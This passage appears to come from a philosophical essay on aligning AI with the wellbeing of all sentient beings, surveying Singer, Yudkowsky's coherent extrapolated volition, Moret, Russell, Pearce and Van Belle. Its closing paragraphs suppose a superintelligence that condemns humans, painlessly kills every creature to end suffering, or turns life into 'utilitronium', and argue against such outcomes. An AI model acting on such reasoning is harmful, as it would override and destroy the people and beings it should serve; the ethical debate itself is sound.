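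People could refuse to give up their future for machines and still owe those machines decent treatment. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, for example, but they may not kill the stranger's child to get their own a better school place. Loyalty to one's own kind doesn't justify factory farming, and it wouldn't entitle a superintelligence to kill humans for the sake of other machines, although it might let the superintelligence put machines first in an emergency.

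### Alignment with all sentient beings

Singer thinks the important question about an AI is whether it would promote the wellbeing of every sentient being it encounters, not whether it is friendly to humans. Most proposals for alignment begin with what humans want. In 2004, for example, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which means a superintelligence should do what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished they were.

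Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the AI should work out the wishes of all sentient beings in this way, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He compares Yudkowsky's version to one that consults only men. After long reflection, men might decide to treat women fairly, but women would be foolish to rely on it. Animals have even less reason to trust humans, given how humans treat them now.

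Moret reports two replies from Stuart Russell. The first is that people already care about animals, so an AI that served human preferences with more foresight than humans have would protect animals too. The second is that it is hard to see why humans should build a machine that cares more about animals than they do. Moret thinks it is too risky to rely on the first reply, because a civilisation that neglected animals could carry wildlife to other planets, where most of it might suffer, or run vast numbers of simulated minds without asking whether they were in pain.

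Moret's comparison with men and women is persuasive about the danger of leaving others out, but it doesn't explain how to include them. Women can say what they want, but it is unclear what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought faster, or whether it would still be a chicken. Chickens also outnumber humans by more than three to one, so people would be a minority if each creature had an equal say. Moret himself says it isn't clear that trying to build his version would be the right choice, all things considered. An AI that gave weight to animal suffering, without trying to infer each animal's ideal wishes, would avoid some of these problems.

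Pearce doubts that an AI friendly only to humans makes sense, and compares it to one friendly only to "Aryans". He notes that Western-educated people tend to find Jains faintly ridiculous for sweeping the ground to avoid treading on insects, but that humans may soon need a superintelligence to be as careful about harming humans. He hopes that a complete superintelligence would understand other minds from the inside. Some people, called mirror-touch synaesthetes, feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched, and Pearce thinks such a person couldn't be unfriendly to you because she would feel your pain. But a machine could predict exactly how people in pain behave without feeling any pain itself. Pearce would call such a machine an idiot savant rather than a superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous.

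An AI that cared about all sentient beings might judge humans harshly. Pearce thinks it might see factory farming as a crime comparable to the Atlantic slave trade. Van Belle asks readers to imagine aliens who will reach Earth in 2040 after watching all our broadcasts, and wonders whether people would try to behave better before they arrived. He expects a superintelligence to make finer moral distinctions than humans do, so it might judge people individually instead of condemning the whole species.

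An AI that condemned humans for how they treat other species might not punish them harshly. If it wanted to stop factory farming, it could close the farms and supply meat grown from cells. Killing the farmers would add to the harm. An AI that wanted only to reduce suffering would be more dangerous, because it could end all suffering on Earth by painlessly killing every creature. An AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might be no safer. Pearce asks how anyone could know that a benevolent superintelligence wouldn't turn all life into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. People who want AI to care about every sentient being therefore also need it to respect what those beings want, and not to kill them for their own good or anyone else's.
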